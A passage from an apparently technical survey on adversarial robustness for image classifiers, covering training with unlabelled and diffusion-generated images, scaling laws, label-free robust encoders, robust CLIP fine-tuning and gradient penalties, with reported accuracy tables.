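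The resulting model had 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under a tuned PGD attack, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the published TRADES model. The same network reached 54.1% robust accuracy when trained by TRADES on the labelled images alone, with early stopping. The unlabelled images also prevented the robust overfitting that otherwise occurred towards the end of training. Under the stronger tests on RobustBench, the model has 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy.

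Extra images alone do not make a model robust. The final model had 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy when it was trained on the same 550,000 images without adversarial examples. Stronger data augmentation could not replace the new images either. Masking out random squares of each training image gave 51.2% robust accuracy and a learned set of image distortions gave 47.4%, both lower than early stopping alone.

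The 531,000 extra images in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, come with true labels, so the researchers could compare training on those labels with training on pseudo-labels. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels.

### Training for steady predictions

Robust self-training assigns each unlabelled image a definite class. An older approach only trains the model to give the same prediction when the image changes slightly. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced this approach in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) to improve clean accuracy when labels are scarce, and developed it further in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017).

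Virtual adversarial training adds a KL-divergence term to the loss, much like the one that TRADES later used. The term doesn't require a label, so the method works on unlabelled images too. It differs from TRADES mainly in how it searches for the change to the image that raises the divergence most.

TRADES starts from a tiny random change because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean image. Virtual adversarial training uses the curvature instead. Close to the image, the divergence for a change r is about ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The worst direction is the one along which the divergence curves most sharply, and multiplying a random direction by H turns it towards that one. If the divergence curves ten times as sharply along one direction as along another, one multiplication turns an equal mix of the two into a ten-to-one mix. The difference between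 two nearby gradients approximates this product, so the program doesn't have to compute H. Miyato and colleagues found that one multiplication was enough for accuracy on clean images.

One cheap step is a weak attack, though. Uesato and colleagues replaced it with ten steps of PGD in a method that they call unsupervised adversarial training with online targets. Each update works as follows:

1. Take some labelled and some unlabelled images.
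2. Compute the standard adversarial training loss on the labelled ones.
3. Record the current model's class probabilities for each clean unlabelled image, then run PGD to push the image away from its most likely class.
4. Add five times the KL divergence between the recorded probabilities and those for the attacked image, and update the weights.

The recorded probabilities have to stay fixed during the update. When the gradient also flowed through them, the model learned to give every class the same probability on unlabelled images. These predictions are constant but do not distinguish between classes, and test accuracy stayed close to chance.

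Their other variant uses fixed targets:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Pseudo-label every unlabelled image once.
3. Run standard adversarial training on all the images together.

This is robust self-training with a different loss in the last step. Uesato and colleagues got their best results by adding the divergence term to the fixed-target loss, a combination they call UAT++.

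Fixed pseudo-labels seem to do more than make predictions steady. With 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, the online variant beat an ℓ∞ version of virtual adversarial training by 6.4 points, but the fixed-target variant did clearly better than both. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports a larger difference. Its WideResNet-28-10 reached 56.5% robust accuracy when trained only for steady predictions on the 500,000 unlabelled images, compared with 62.5% for robust self-training. One likely reason is that an ordinary classifier labels images more accurately than a robust model that is still training.

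### Few labels, wrong labels and unrelated images

Uesato and colleagues hid most of the labels in CIFAR-10 to test how few are enough. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 under a 20-step attack.

| Training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4,000 labelled | 32.5% |
| 1,000 labelled, plus unlabelled | 47.7% |
| 2,000 labelled, plus unlabelled | 51.9% |
| 4,000 labelled, plus 32,000 unlabelled | 54.1% |
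| 36,000 labelled | 55.5% |

By these figures, unlabelled images brought 94% of the gain from labelled ones, slightly less than the paper's figure of over 95%. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels and a budget of 0.01, adding unlabelled images raised robust accuracy from 66.0% to 84.4%, compared with 86.2% when every label was used. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports similar results. With the large web set added, 8,000 labels were enough to match the best fully supervised model, and 2,000 came within two points of it. These two results slightly understate the number of labels needed, because the classifier that selected the web images had trained on all 50,000 labels.

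Wrong pseudo-labels reduce robust accuracy only slightly. Uesato and colleagues raised the labelling classifier's error rate from 7% to 48% by training it on fewer and fewer images. Robust accuracy barely changed until about 23% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Even when 48% were wrong, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images. In ordinary training, however, each extra percentage point of wrong pseudo-labels lowered clean accuracy by about 0.8 points.

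Their explanation is that most robust errors are boundary errors, where the model is right until an attacker changes its answer. The 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues made boundary errors on about 41% of all images and got 13% wrong without an attack. A cat image labelled "dog" teaches the model the wrong class, but still teaches it to give the same answer throughout the permitted region.

Unrelated images are a bigger problem. In the 4,000-label test, unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images gave 48.6% robust accuracy, 5.5 points less than unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. Uesato and colleagues then used all the CIFAR-10 labels and varied the number of images from 80 Million Tiny Images. The robust accuracies below are for a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

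| Web images added | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 49.0% |

With the same network, the best web set improved on TRADES by less than a percentage point, and the largest set made the model worse. A deeper, 106-layer network benefited more from the 200,000 images and reached 56.3%. RobustBench lists this model at 86.46% clean and 56.03% robust accuracy.

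Surprisingly, adding 500,000 images hurt here, although the same number from the same collection helped robust self-training a lot. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant images. They had ranked candidates with a classifier trained only on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and such a classifier can assign high confidence to a picture of something else. The selection for robust self-training used the extra "none of these" class. That difference may well explain the result, but the two projects also used different losses, batch sizes and networks.

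In a more controlled test, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* replaced some or all of its web images with random ones, keeping the total at 500,000. There was still a noticeable gain when half the images were relevant, and entirely random images neither helped nor hurt adversarial training. Adding more images had diminishing returns, since 100,000 gave about half the gain of 500,000. The collection contained few other relevant images, so larger training sets needed another source.

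### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It produces a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each of several steps. The image's label is either a classifier's prediction, as in robust self-training, or the class the user chose for the model to generate.

The generator for CIFAR-10 is trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so RobustBench does not count its output as extra data. The generated images can still help, because a robust classifier needs many varied examples of each class and a good generator can supply millions.

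The RobustBench results for two networks show the effect of more and better images:

| Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million generated, 2021 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million generated, 2021 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated, 2023 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
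| WideResNet-70-16 | Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated, 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The 2023 rows come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which used a newer generator, EDM. Increasing the number of older generated images from 1 million to 100 million had raised robust accuracy by two or three points. Using 20 to 50 million EDM images instead raised it by about four more points, and raised clean accuracy by nearly five. The training recipes also differ, so not all of this improvement is due to the generator.

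In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues changed only the mixture of training images to isolate the images' effect. They trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate, on CIFAR-10 and 50 million images generated by EDM. They measured robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack.

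| Share of generated images in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Generated images raised robust accuracy by 17 points and clean accuracy by about as much. With enough of them, removing all the real images made almost no difference. Transformers overfit small datasets more than WideResNets do, so these gains are probably close to the largest any network would get.

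### Scaling laws for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used nearly every image only once in training each model. They also varied image quality by changing the generator and its number of steps. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The generator EDM had an FID of 35.5 with 5 steps and 1.8 with 20.

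They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and B′ and E′ depend on the FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. The fit gave α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, so doubling either the network or the dataset reduces the corresponding term by only about 15%.

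Their largest model had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, drawn from 300 million different ones. With an FID of 1.65, that of their best generator, the formula gives

L ≈ 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.56 = 0.70

A separate fit predicts about 74% accuracy under 40-step PGD from this loss. The actual model reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives an accuracy about one point lower than 40-step PGD, so the prediction was good. The model's clean accuracy was 93.68%, and it ranks first on RobustBench by best known robust accuracy.

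The last term accounts for most of the predicted loss. If the network and dataset grew without limit but image quality stayed the same, accuracy would level off at about 84%. Perfect images would lower E′ from 0.56 to 0.48 and raise the maximum accuracy to about 90%.

The formula also showed that earlier models had wasted computation. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, which is more than 10²¹ for the largest model. (By the paper's count, a step with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. It takes eleven passes, but those for the attack don't need gradients for the weights.) As the available computation increases, N and D should grow at about the same rate, and the previous record-holder was too large for its 50 million images. A network less than a third its size, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59%, compared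 with 70.69% for the record-holder.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The estimate extrapolates the fit by many orders of magnitude and assumes that training methods never improve, but it is still good evidence that scale alone won't close the gap with any realistic amount of computation. Debenedetti and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a smaller study whose scaling laws leave out image quality.

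### Images that people get wrong too

Some attacked images may no longer show their original class, which could help explain the 90% ceiling. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions and then the clean ones, and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions.

The three people classified an average of about 64% of the attacked images correctly, some 25 percentage points less than for the clean ones. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 images invalid because fewer than two of the four testers named the original class and no person named it with high confidence. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same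 mistake as the model. For example, a change of 8/255 made a horse look like a dog.

The standard budget is based on the assumption that no permitted change alters an image's true label. That assumption seems to fail for at least 7% of CIFAR-10 test images when the attacked model is robust enough. Attacks on less robust models usually produce changes that look like noise, so the problem was less visible in earlier tests.

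However, the close match with the ceiling could be a coincidence. There were only three people, they also mislabelled roughly a tenth of the clean images, and nobody had designed the attacks to fool them. Bartoldson and colleagues also report that the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% without the invalid images. That figure is too favourable, because they looked for invalid images only among those the model misclassified, and some of the images it classified "correctly" may also have been invalid.

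### Results since the scaling laws

Wu and colleagues have since passed the 73.71% record with their larger transformer, published at the AAAI conference in 2025. It has 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They trained it on the 50 million EDM images from 2023, not on 300 million newer ones. The model isn't among the RobustBench entries from April 2026. AutoAttack is the only test reported for it, but it has no unusual component likely to mask gradients.

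Much of the gain came from longer training. The same transformer had reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs, and the record took 10,000 epochs. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, and assuming the usual 50,000 images per epoch, the longer run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors. They also reached 44.07% on CIFAR-100, where the previous best was 42.67%.

On ImageNet, the largest gain has come from real images. AdvXL (2024) combined a model of about a billion weights with about a billion web images and reached 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with an average of 46.7% for the adversarially trained ImageNet models on RobustBench. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formula only to WideResNets on CIFAR-10, so it does not give an upper limit on robust accuracy for AdvXL or the transformers of Wu and colleagues.

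## Training robust image encoders without labels

Robust self-training needs labelled images from the start, whereas self-supervised adversarial training postpones the labels until nearly all of the network has been trained.

An image classifier consists of an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called its representation, and a final linear layer, which turns the representation into class scores. In a ResNet-18 for ten classes, the encoder has about 11 million weights and the final layer has 5,130. If an encoder could learn to keep its representation stable under attack using only unlabelled images, only the final layer would need labels for training.

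### Attacking without a label

A label-free attack changes an image so that its representation moves away from that of the clean image or of another view of the same image. A view is a copy with a random crop, flip or change of colour. Both kinds of attack lower the cosine similarity between the two representations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Attacks that compare two views usually raise the contrastive loss of SimCLR, a method from 2020 for training encoders without labels. For a view with representation z, another view of the same image (the positive, z⁺) and views of other images (the negatives, zⱼ), the loss is

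ℓ = −log( e^{sim(z, z⁺)/τ} / ( e^{sim(z, z⁺)/τ} + Σⱼ e^{sim(z, zⱼ)/τ} ) )

Here sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant, often 0.5. The loss is the cross-entropy for picking out the matching view. Suppose the matching view has a similarity of 0.9 and two negatives have 0.1 and −0.1. The matching view then gets a probability of 0.75, and the loss is 0.29. An attack can raise this loss without knowing what any of the images show. If it lowers the matching view's similarity to 0.3 and raises the negatives' to 0.6 and 0.1, the probability falls to 0.29 and the loss rises to 1.25.

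This task does not use class labels, so the loss pushes the representation of a cat image away from those of other cat images as well as those of trucks. In SimCLR, a batch of 512 images gives each view 1,022 negatives, and on CIFAR-10 about 102 of them belong to the same class as the view.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) described an early method in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training*. It moves each image's representation towards those of 300 training images from a different class. They wrote that the process needs no true labels, but it still requires some way to tell which images belong to a different class.

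### RoCL and ACL

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used the contrastive loss both to attack and to train. Their method, RoCL, handles each batch of 512 images as follows:

1. Make two random views, a and b, of every image. A crop can keep as little as 8% of the picture.
2. Run 7 steps of PGD on a, within 8/255, to raise its contrastive loss against b and the negatives. Call the result a′.
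3. Compute the training loss ℓ(a; b, a′) + ℓ(a′; b)/256. The first term treats both b and a′ as positives for a, and the second treats b as the positive for a′.
4. Update the encoder and the projector, a small network that turns the representation into the 128 numbers used in the loss.

Training lasts 1,000 epochs and took about 42 hours on two graphics cards. The projector is then no longer needed.

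RoCL's robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack loss. With a linear classifier added afterwards, its accuracy under PGD was 40.3% when the attack used the contrastive loss and 9.3% when the attack used cosine similarity alone.

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents ACL, which attacks both views of an image and adds the contrastive loss for the attacked pair to the loss for the clean pair. ACL keeps separate sets of batch normalisation parameters, which rescale the network's internal signals, for clean and attacked images because the two produce signals with different statistics. All other weights are shared, but the encoder's accuracy depends heavily on which set it uses. With an ordinary linear classifier on top, the encoder had 91.0% clean and 0.2% robust accuracy using the clean set, and 79.8% and 30.3% using the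 adversarial set.

### Where the labels return

An encoder cannot name a class by itself, so every result for these methods depends on a later stage that uses labels. There are three common choices:

- **Standard linear fine-tuning** freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on clean, labelled images. It involves no attack, so any robustness comes from the encoder.
- **Adversarial linear fine-tuning** also freezes the encoder, but trains the classifier on adversarial examples made with the true labels.
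- **Adversarial full fine-tuning** updates every weight by supervised adversarial training. The label-free stage then only supplies a better starting point.

Ordinary training of the whole network destroys the robustness that the encoder has learned. *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) confirmed that adversarial training of the linear layer alone left an ordinary encoder with 0% robust accuracy.

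### What later methods changed

*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvCL, which attacks the whole, unaltered image instead of a crop because an attacker will do the same at test time. This raised robust accuracy under PGD from 42.5% to 50.2%. Adding a view that contains only the image's fine detail raised it by another 0.3 points. AdvCL also uses a second encoder, trained on ImageNet without labels, to group the training images into clusters, which it treats as classes. Removing the clusters lowered robust accuracy by about 1.6 points.

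Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, attributed much of the remaining gap to the random alterations of the training images. Contrastive learning needs heavy cropping and recolouring to learn good features. But heavily altered training images differ from the unaltered test images, so robustness learned on the training images transfers poorly to the test images. By one statistical measure, the difference was six times as large as with the mild alterations used in supervised adversarial training. Some crops were entirely black or white, which made images from different classes identical.

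They varied the strength of the alterations from 0 (only flips) to 1 (the usual setting). ACL had 37.6% robust accuracy at full strength and 41.8% at 0.5, still well below the 46.2% of their supervised baseline. Their method, DynACL, therefore starts at 1 and lowers the strength in steps to 0:

s(t) = 1 − ⌊t/K⌋ · K/T

Here t is the current epoch, T is the total number of epochs and K is the number of epochs between steps. With T = 1,000 and K = 50, the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. As it falls, the loss gives more weight to the attacked views. A variant called DynACL++ then clusters the images and runs 25 more epochs with the cluster numbers as pseudo-labels.

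*Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes DeACL, which separates learning representations from making them robust. A teacher first learns from unlabelled images with no attack. A student then learns to match the teacher on clean images and to keep its representation stable under attack. Contrastive learning takes about ten times as many epochs as supervised learning, and a 5-step attack multiplies the compute for each epoch by six. Doing both at once therefore takes about 60 times as much compute as ordinary supervised training, while doing them one after the other takes about 16 times as much.

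ProFeAT uses the same arrangement. With teacher T, student S and attacked image x̃, it minimises

−cos(T(x), S(x)) − 8 · cos(S(x), S(x̃))

It computes this loss on both the representations and the outputs of the teacher's projector, which the two networks share, and averages the two values. The attack lowers the similarity between the student's representations of the clean and attacked images, and between the projector outputs for the teacher on the clean image and the student on the attacked image.

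Addepalli and colleagues added the projector because the teacher had learned to tell individual images apart, which is not quite what a classifier needs. A student that copies the teacher's representation exactly also copies this bias. Matching the projector's output instead leaves the student's representation freer to differ from the teacher's. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10, adding the projector to DeACL raised clean accuracy from 52.9% to 57.7% but raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. Altering the student's images more heavily, while altering the teacher's only mildly, raised robust accuracy more, from 24.7% to 27.1%.

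### Results with a frozen encoder

The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 with standard linear fine-tuning. Addepalli and colleagues collected or measured nearly all of them. The last column gives their count of passes over the training set, including those used to train the teacher.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, with labels | 83.7% | 49.4% | 47.6% | 1,210 |
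| RoCL | 79.9% | 39.5% | 28.4% | 6,000 |
| ACL | 77.9% | 42.9% | 39.1% | 12,000 |
| AdvCL | 80.9% | 50.5% | 42.6% | 13,000 |
| DynACL | 77.4% | not given | 45.0% | 12,000 |
| DynACL++ | 79.8% | not given | 46.5% | 12,300 |
| DeACL | 80.1% | 53.0% | 48.2% | 1,700 |
| ProFeAT | 81.7% | 49.6% | 47.0% | 1,800 |

(The AutoAttack figure for RoCL comes from Fan and colleagues. Addepalli and colleagues print 23.4%, which looks like a copying error, since their other figures for RoCL are identical. Their count for RoCL also assumes 5 attack steps rather than 7.)

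AdvCL and DeACL both beat TRADES under PGD, but under AutoAttack, AdvCL falls five points behind TRADES and DeACL's lead shrinks to about half a point. Kim and colleagues had described RoCL as comparable to supervised methods because it reached 47.7% under PGD with adversarial linear fine-tuning, against 48.0% for TRADES. But with a standard linear classifier, RoCL loses 11 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, while TRADES loses fewer than two. Their own results gave reason for caution, since RoCL's accuracy varied widely between attacks. It was 77.4% under a Carlini-Wagner attack but only 40.3% under PGD.

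Other papers also show signs of weak attacks. Chen and colleagues reported 51.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.03 for an encoder that had never seen an adversarial example, combined with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Kim and colleagues measured 0.6% for an ordinary SimCLR encoder at almost the same budget. The encoders and classifiers differ, but I suspect that the gap comes mainly from the strength of the attack. In *C-LEAD* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sur, 2025), a contrastively trained ResNet-50 has 68.7% accuracy under PGD but 55.3% under FGSM, which is usually the weaker attack. This suggests that PGD got stuck, and the paper does not report results under AutoAttack.

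Labels seem to matter less on a larger network. These are AutoAttack results for a WideResNet-34-10, again with a frozen encoder:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, with labels | 85.5% | 51.6% | 59.9% | 25.7% |
| DynACL++ | 81.0% | 45.5% | 52.6% | 20.6% |
| DeACL | 83.8% | 48.9% | 52.9% | 23.8% |
| ProFeAT | 87.6% | 52.0% | 61.1% | 26.8% |

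ProFeAT beats TRADES in all four columns, but its lead depends on the heavier alterations of the student's images. Without them, ProFeAT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 56.6% on clean images and 25.3% under GAMA, an attack nearly as strong as AutoAttack, while TRADES had 61.1% and 25.9%. The comparison shows only that a label-free encoder can match a common supervised baseline.

The methods that train for longer are hard to justify on compute. *Adversarial Momentum-Contrastive Pre-Training* (2020) roughly matched ACL with a fifth of the epochs and half the batch size, but DeACL and ProFeAT are more robust and also need far fewer passes than ACL.

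### Results after adversarial full fine-tuning

When labels are available for every image, label-free pre-training can still help. Fan and colleagues ran adversarial full fine-tuning on ResNet-18 encoders and tested them with AutoAttack:

| Pre-training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, supervised training only | 79.9% | 46.2% | 52.2% | 21.6% |
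| RoCL | 81.0% | 47.9% | 55.1% | 22.4% |
| ACL | 82.2% | 49.3% | 56.6% | 23.6% |
| AdvCL | 83.6% | 49.8% | 56.8% | 24.7% |

Every method improves on supervised training in both clean and robust accuracy. Even RoCL, which did poorly with a frozen encoder, gains 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, so results for frozen and fine-tuned encoders should not be listed in the same column. The benefit may be smaller for larger networks. For ACL, Jiang and colleagues measured a gain of 3.5 points under PGD on a ResNet-18, but only 1.3 on a WideResNet-34-10.

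An encoder pre-trained with ACL reached 47.4% robust accuracy after one epoch of fine-tuning, while training from random weights took 75 epochs to reach the same accuracy. The whole process doesn't save compute, though, because pre-training takes 1,000 epochs.

The case for pre-training is much stronger when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues pre-trained on all the CIFAR-10 images, used the few labelled ones to produce pseudo-labels for the rest, and then ran adversarial training. They compared this with UAT++, the combined method of Uesato and colleagues, without pre-training. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under PGD attack.

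| Labels available | UAT++, clean | UAT++, robust | With ACL, clean | With ACL, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.8% | 50.4% | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| 1% | 41.9% | 30.5% | 75.7% | 50.7% |

With 1% of the labels, about 50 per class, ACL pre-training adds 20 percentage points of robust accuracy. Most of this gain comes from more accurate pseudo-labels, which were 86.7% correct with ACL and 37.7% correct without it. The lower figure is far below the accuracy at which wrong labels do little harm.

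Label-free encoders also transfer well to new data. Addepalli and colleagues took WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them adversarially for 25 epochs on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset. ProFeAT's encoder reached 74.1% accuracy on clean images and 36.0% under the GAMA attack, compared with 64.6% and 32.8% for an encoder trained with labels.

### When the attack serves the wrong task

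Training against label-free attacks does not always produce useful robustness. In *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021) added a second task to supervised adversarial training. The network classified each image and also predicted either how far a copy had been rotated or how its pieces had been shuffled, neither of which requires human labels. When the attack used only the loss for this second task, the model was much less robust than one from ordinary adversarial training. They give no figure for the difference, but explain that the model had not trained against the kind of change used to test it.

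A linear example shows how large the mismatch can be. The earlier classifier has 3,072 weights of ±0.01, so an attacker can move its score by 0.96 at 8/255. Suppose the rotation score has weights of the same size, and their signs match those of the class weights at 60% of the inputs. An attack on the rotation score still changes every input by the full budget, but 40% of the changes push the class score the wrong way for the attacker. The class score therefore moves by only 0.96 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.19. Training on these examples exposes the classifier to only a fifth of the score change that a direct attack on the class score can cause.

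Attacks on the whole representation avoid part of this problem. If no permitted change moves the representation by more than a distance r, then the gap between the scores of classes A and B cannot change by more than

r · ‖w_A − w_B‖₂

where w_A and w_B are the final layer's weights for the two classes. This holds for any classes that somebody chooses later. A rotation loss offers no such limit, because the rotation scores can stay the same while the rest of the representation moves. The limit is not a certificate, though, since training only reduces the movement that its attacks find. It also shows where a label-free encoder may waste effort, because it learns to resist movement in directions that the final classifier ignores.

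Kucer and colleagues got their best results by attacking both losses together. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. All the models were trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.5% | 44.7% | 34.6% |
| Rotation task on clean images | 86.6% | 44.5% | 33.9% |
| Rotation task on attacked images, attack uses the class loss | 86.2% | 45.8% | 35.5% |
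| Rotation task on attacked images, attack uses both losses | 84.6% | 48.1% | 38.8% |

The extra task on clean images raises clean accuracy but slightly lowers robustness. Attacking both losses gains 3.4 points at 8/255, but the baseline is weak. Wang and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 did better than this baseline, even under AutoAttack. Kucer and colleagues kept the weights with the best clean accuracy rather than the best robust accuracy, so robust overfitting probably lowered their figures.

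### Vision-language encoders

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, allows a more direct test of whether labels help, because researchers have made its image encoder robust both with and without them. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar representations, or embeddings. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training images for those classes. Ordinary CLIP has almost no robustness to white-box attacks.

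TeCoA, introduced by Mao and colleagues (2022) in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, fine-tunes the image encoder φ with labels. Its loss is cross-entropy over the captions' embeddings t_k:

max_δ −log( e^{cos(φ(x+δ), t_y)/τ} / Σ_k e^{cos(φ(x+δ), t_k)/τ} )

FARE, introduced by Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) in *Robust CLIP*, uses neither labels nor captions. It keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original encoder and minimises

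max_δ ‖φ(x+δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂²

The permitted changes include leaving the image unchanged, so this one term also keeps clean embeddings near their original positions. If an image's embedding never moves more than r from its original position, its dot product with any text embedding of length 1 changes by at most r. TeCoA only has to rank the correct caption above the others in its training set, so it can discard details that don't separate those classes, even if another task needs them.

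The published results fit this difference. When both methods fine-tune on ImageNet, TeCoA is more accurate on ImageNet, with and without an attack. On other datasets, FARE keeps noticeably more of CLIP's clean zero-shot accuracy and is about as robust. Both have lower clean accuracy than the original encoder.

The difference matters more for models that reuse the encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo feed CLIP's image embeddings into a language model, which then describes the picture or answers questions about it. Because FARE's embeddings stay close to the originals, its encoder can replace CLIP's without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues found that with FARE's encoder, these systems resisted attacks designed to force a chosen output and kept more of their performance on unaltered images than they did with TeCoA's.

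*LORE* (2025) keeps FARE's label-free approach but explicitly limits how far clean embeddings may drift, to preserve more clean accuracy. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training on web images and their captions from the start, instead of fine-tuning. It reports much higher robustness on ImageNet, but adversarially pre-training a CLIP model takes far more compute than fine-tuning an existing one.

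## Limiting how far the output can move: gradient penalties, Lipschitz networks and bound propagation

Robust encoders learn to keep their representations stable under the attacks used in training, but a stronger attack may still move them. Other defences can train without running an attack because they limit this movement by calculation. Gradient penalties make the loss change slowly around each training image, but they can't certify that a prediction is stable. Lipschitz networks and interval bound propagation can, because they limit how far the output can move for every permitted input. All three methods train with true labels.

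### A penalty in place of an attack

For a small change δ to an image, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where g is the input gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The attacker gains most by setting δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), which is the FGSM step. Each term then adds ε|gᵢ|, and the loss rises to

L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. Minimising this expression amounts to adversarial training on a loss that is exactly linear around each image, and it needs only the gradient at the clean image. For an ℓ2 budget, the penalty is ε times the ℓ2 norm of the gradient.

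In the earlier two-input model, the approximation overestimates how far the score can fall. The gradient of the score at the clean input is (2, −2), with an ℓ1 norm of 4, so the formula predicts a drop of 0.12 at ε = 0.03. The true worst drop is 0.08, because the gradient changes sign at x₂ = 0.41. The approximation can also underestimate the drop, when the slope is gentle at the image but steep nearby.

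Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, worked out what else a model needs besides a small gradient. Suppose the model is always right while its loss ℓ is below ℓ₀, and let ω(ε) be the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget. No permitted change can fool the model if

ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖

with the norm of the gradient chosen to match the budget, as above. A defence that shrinks the gradient by making all the class scores nearly equal therefore gains nothing, because it shrinks ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) as well. In practice ω(ε) can only be estimated for all but the simplest networks, so the inequality does not give a certificate.

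The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be tiny where the model is very confident, even if the class scores change quickly there. A Jacobian penalty avoids this problem by penalising the gradients of all the class scores directly. These gradients are the rows of the Jacobian matrix, and computing them exactly takes a backward pass for each class.

### From double backpropagation to finite differences

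Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace the gradient penalty to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation" to improve accuracy on new data. The name refers to the two backward passes used in training. The first computes the input gradient, and the second computes how the size of that gradient depends on the weights.

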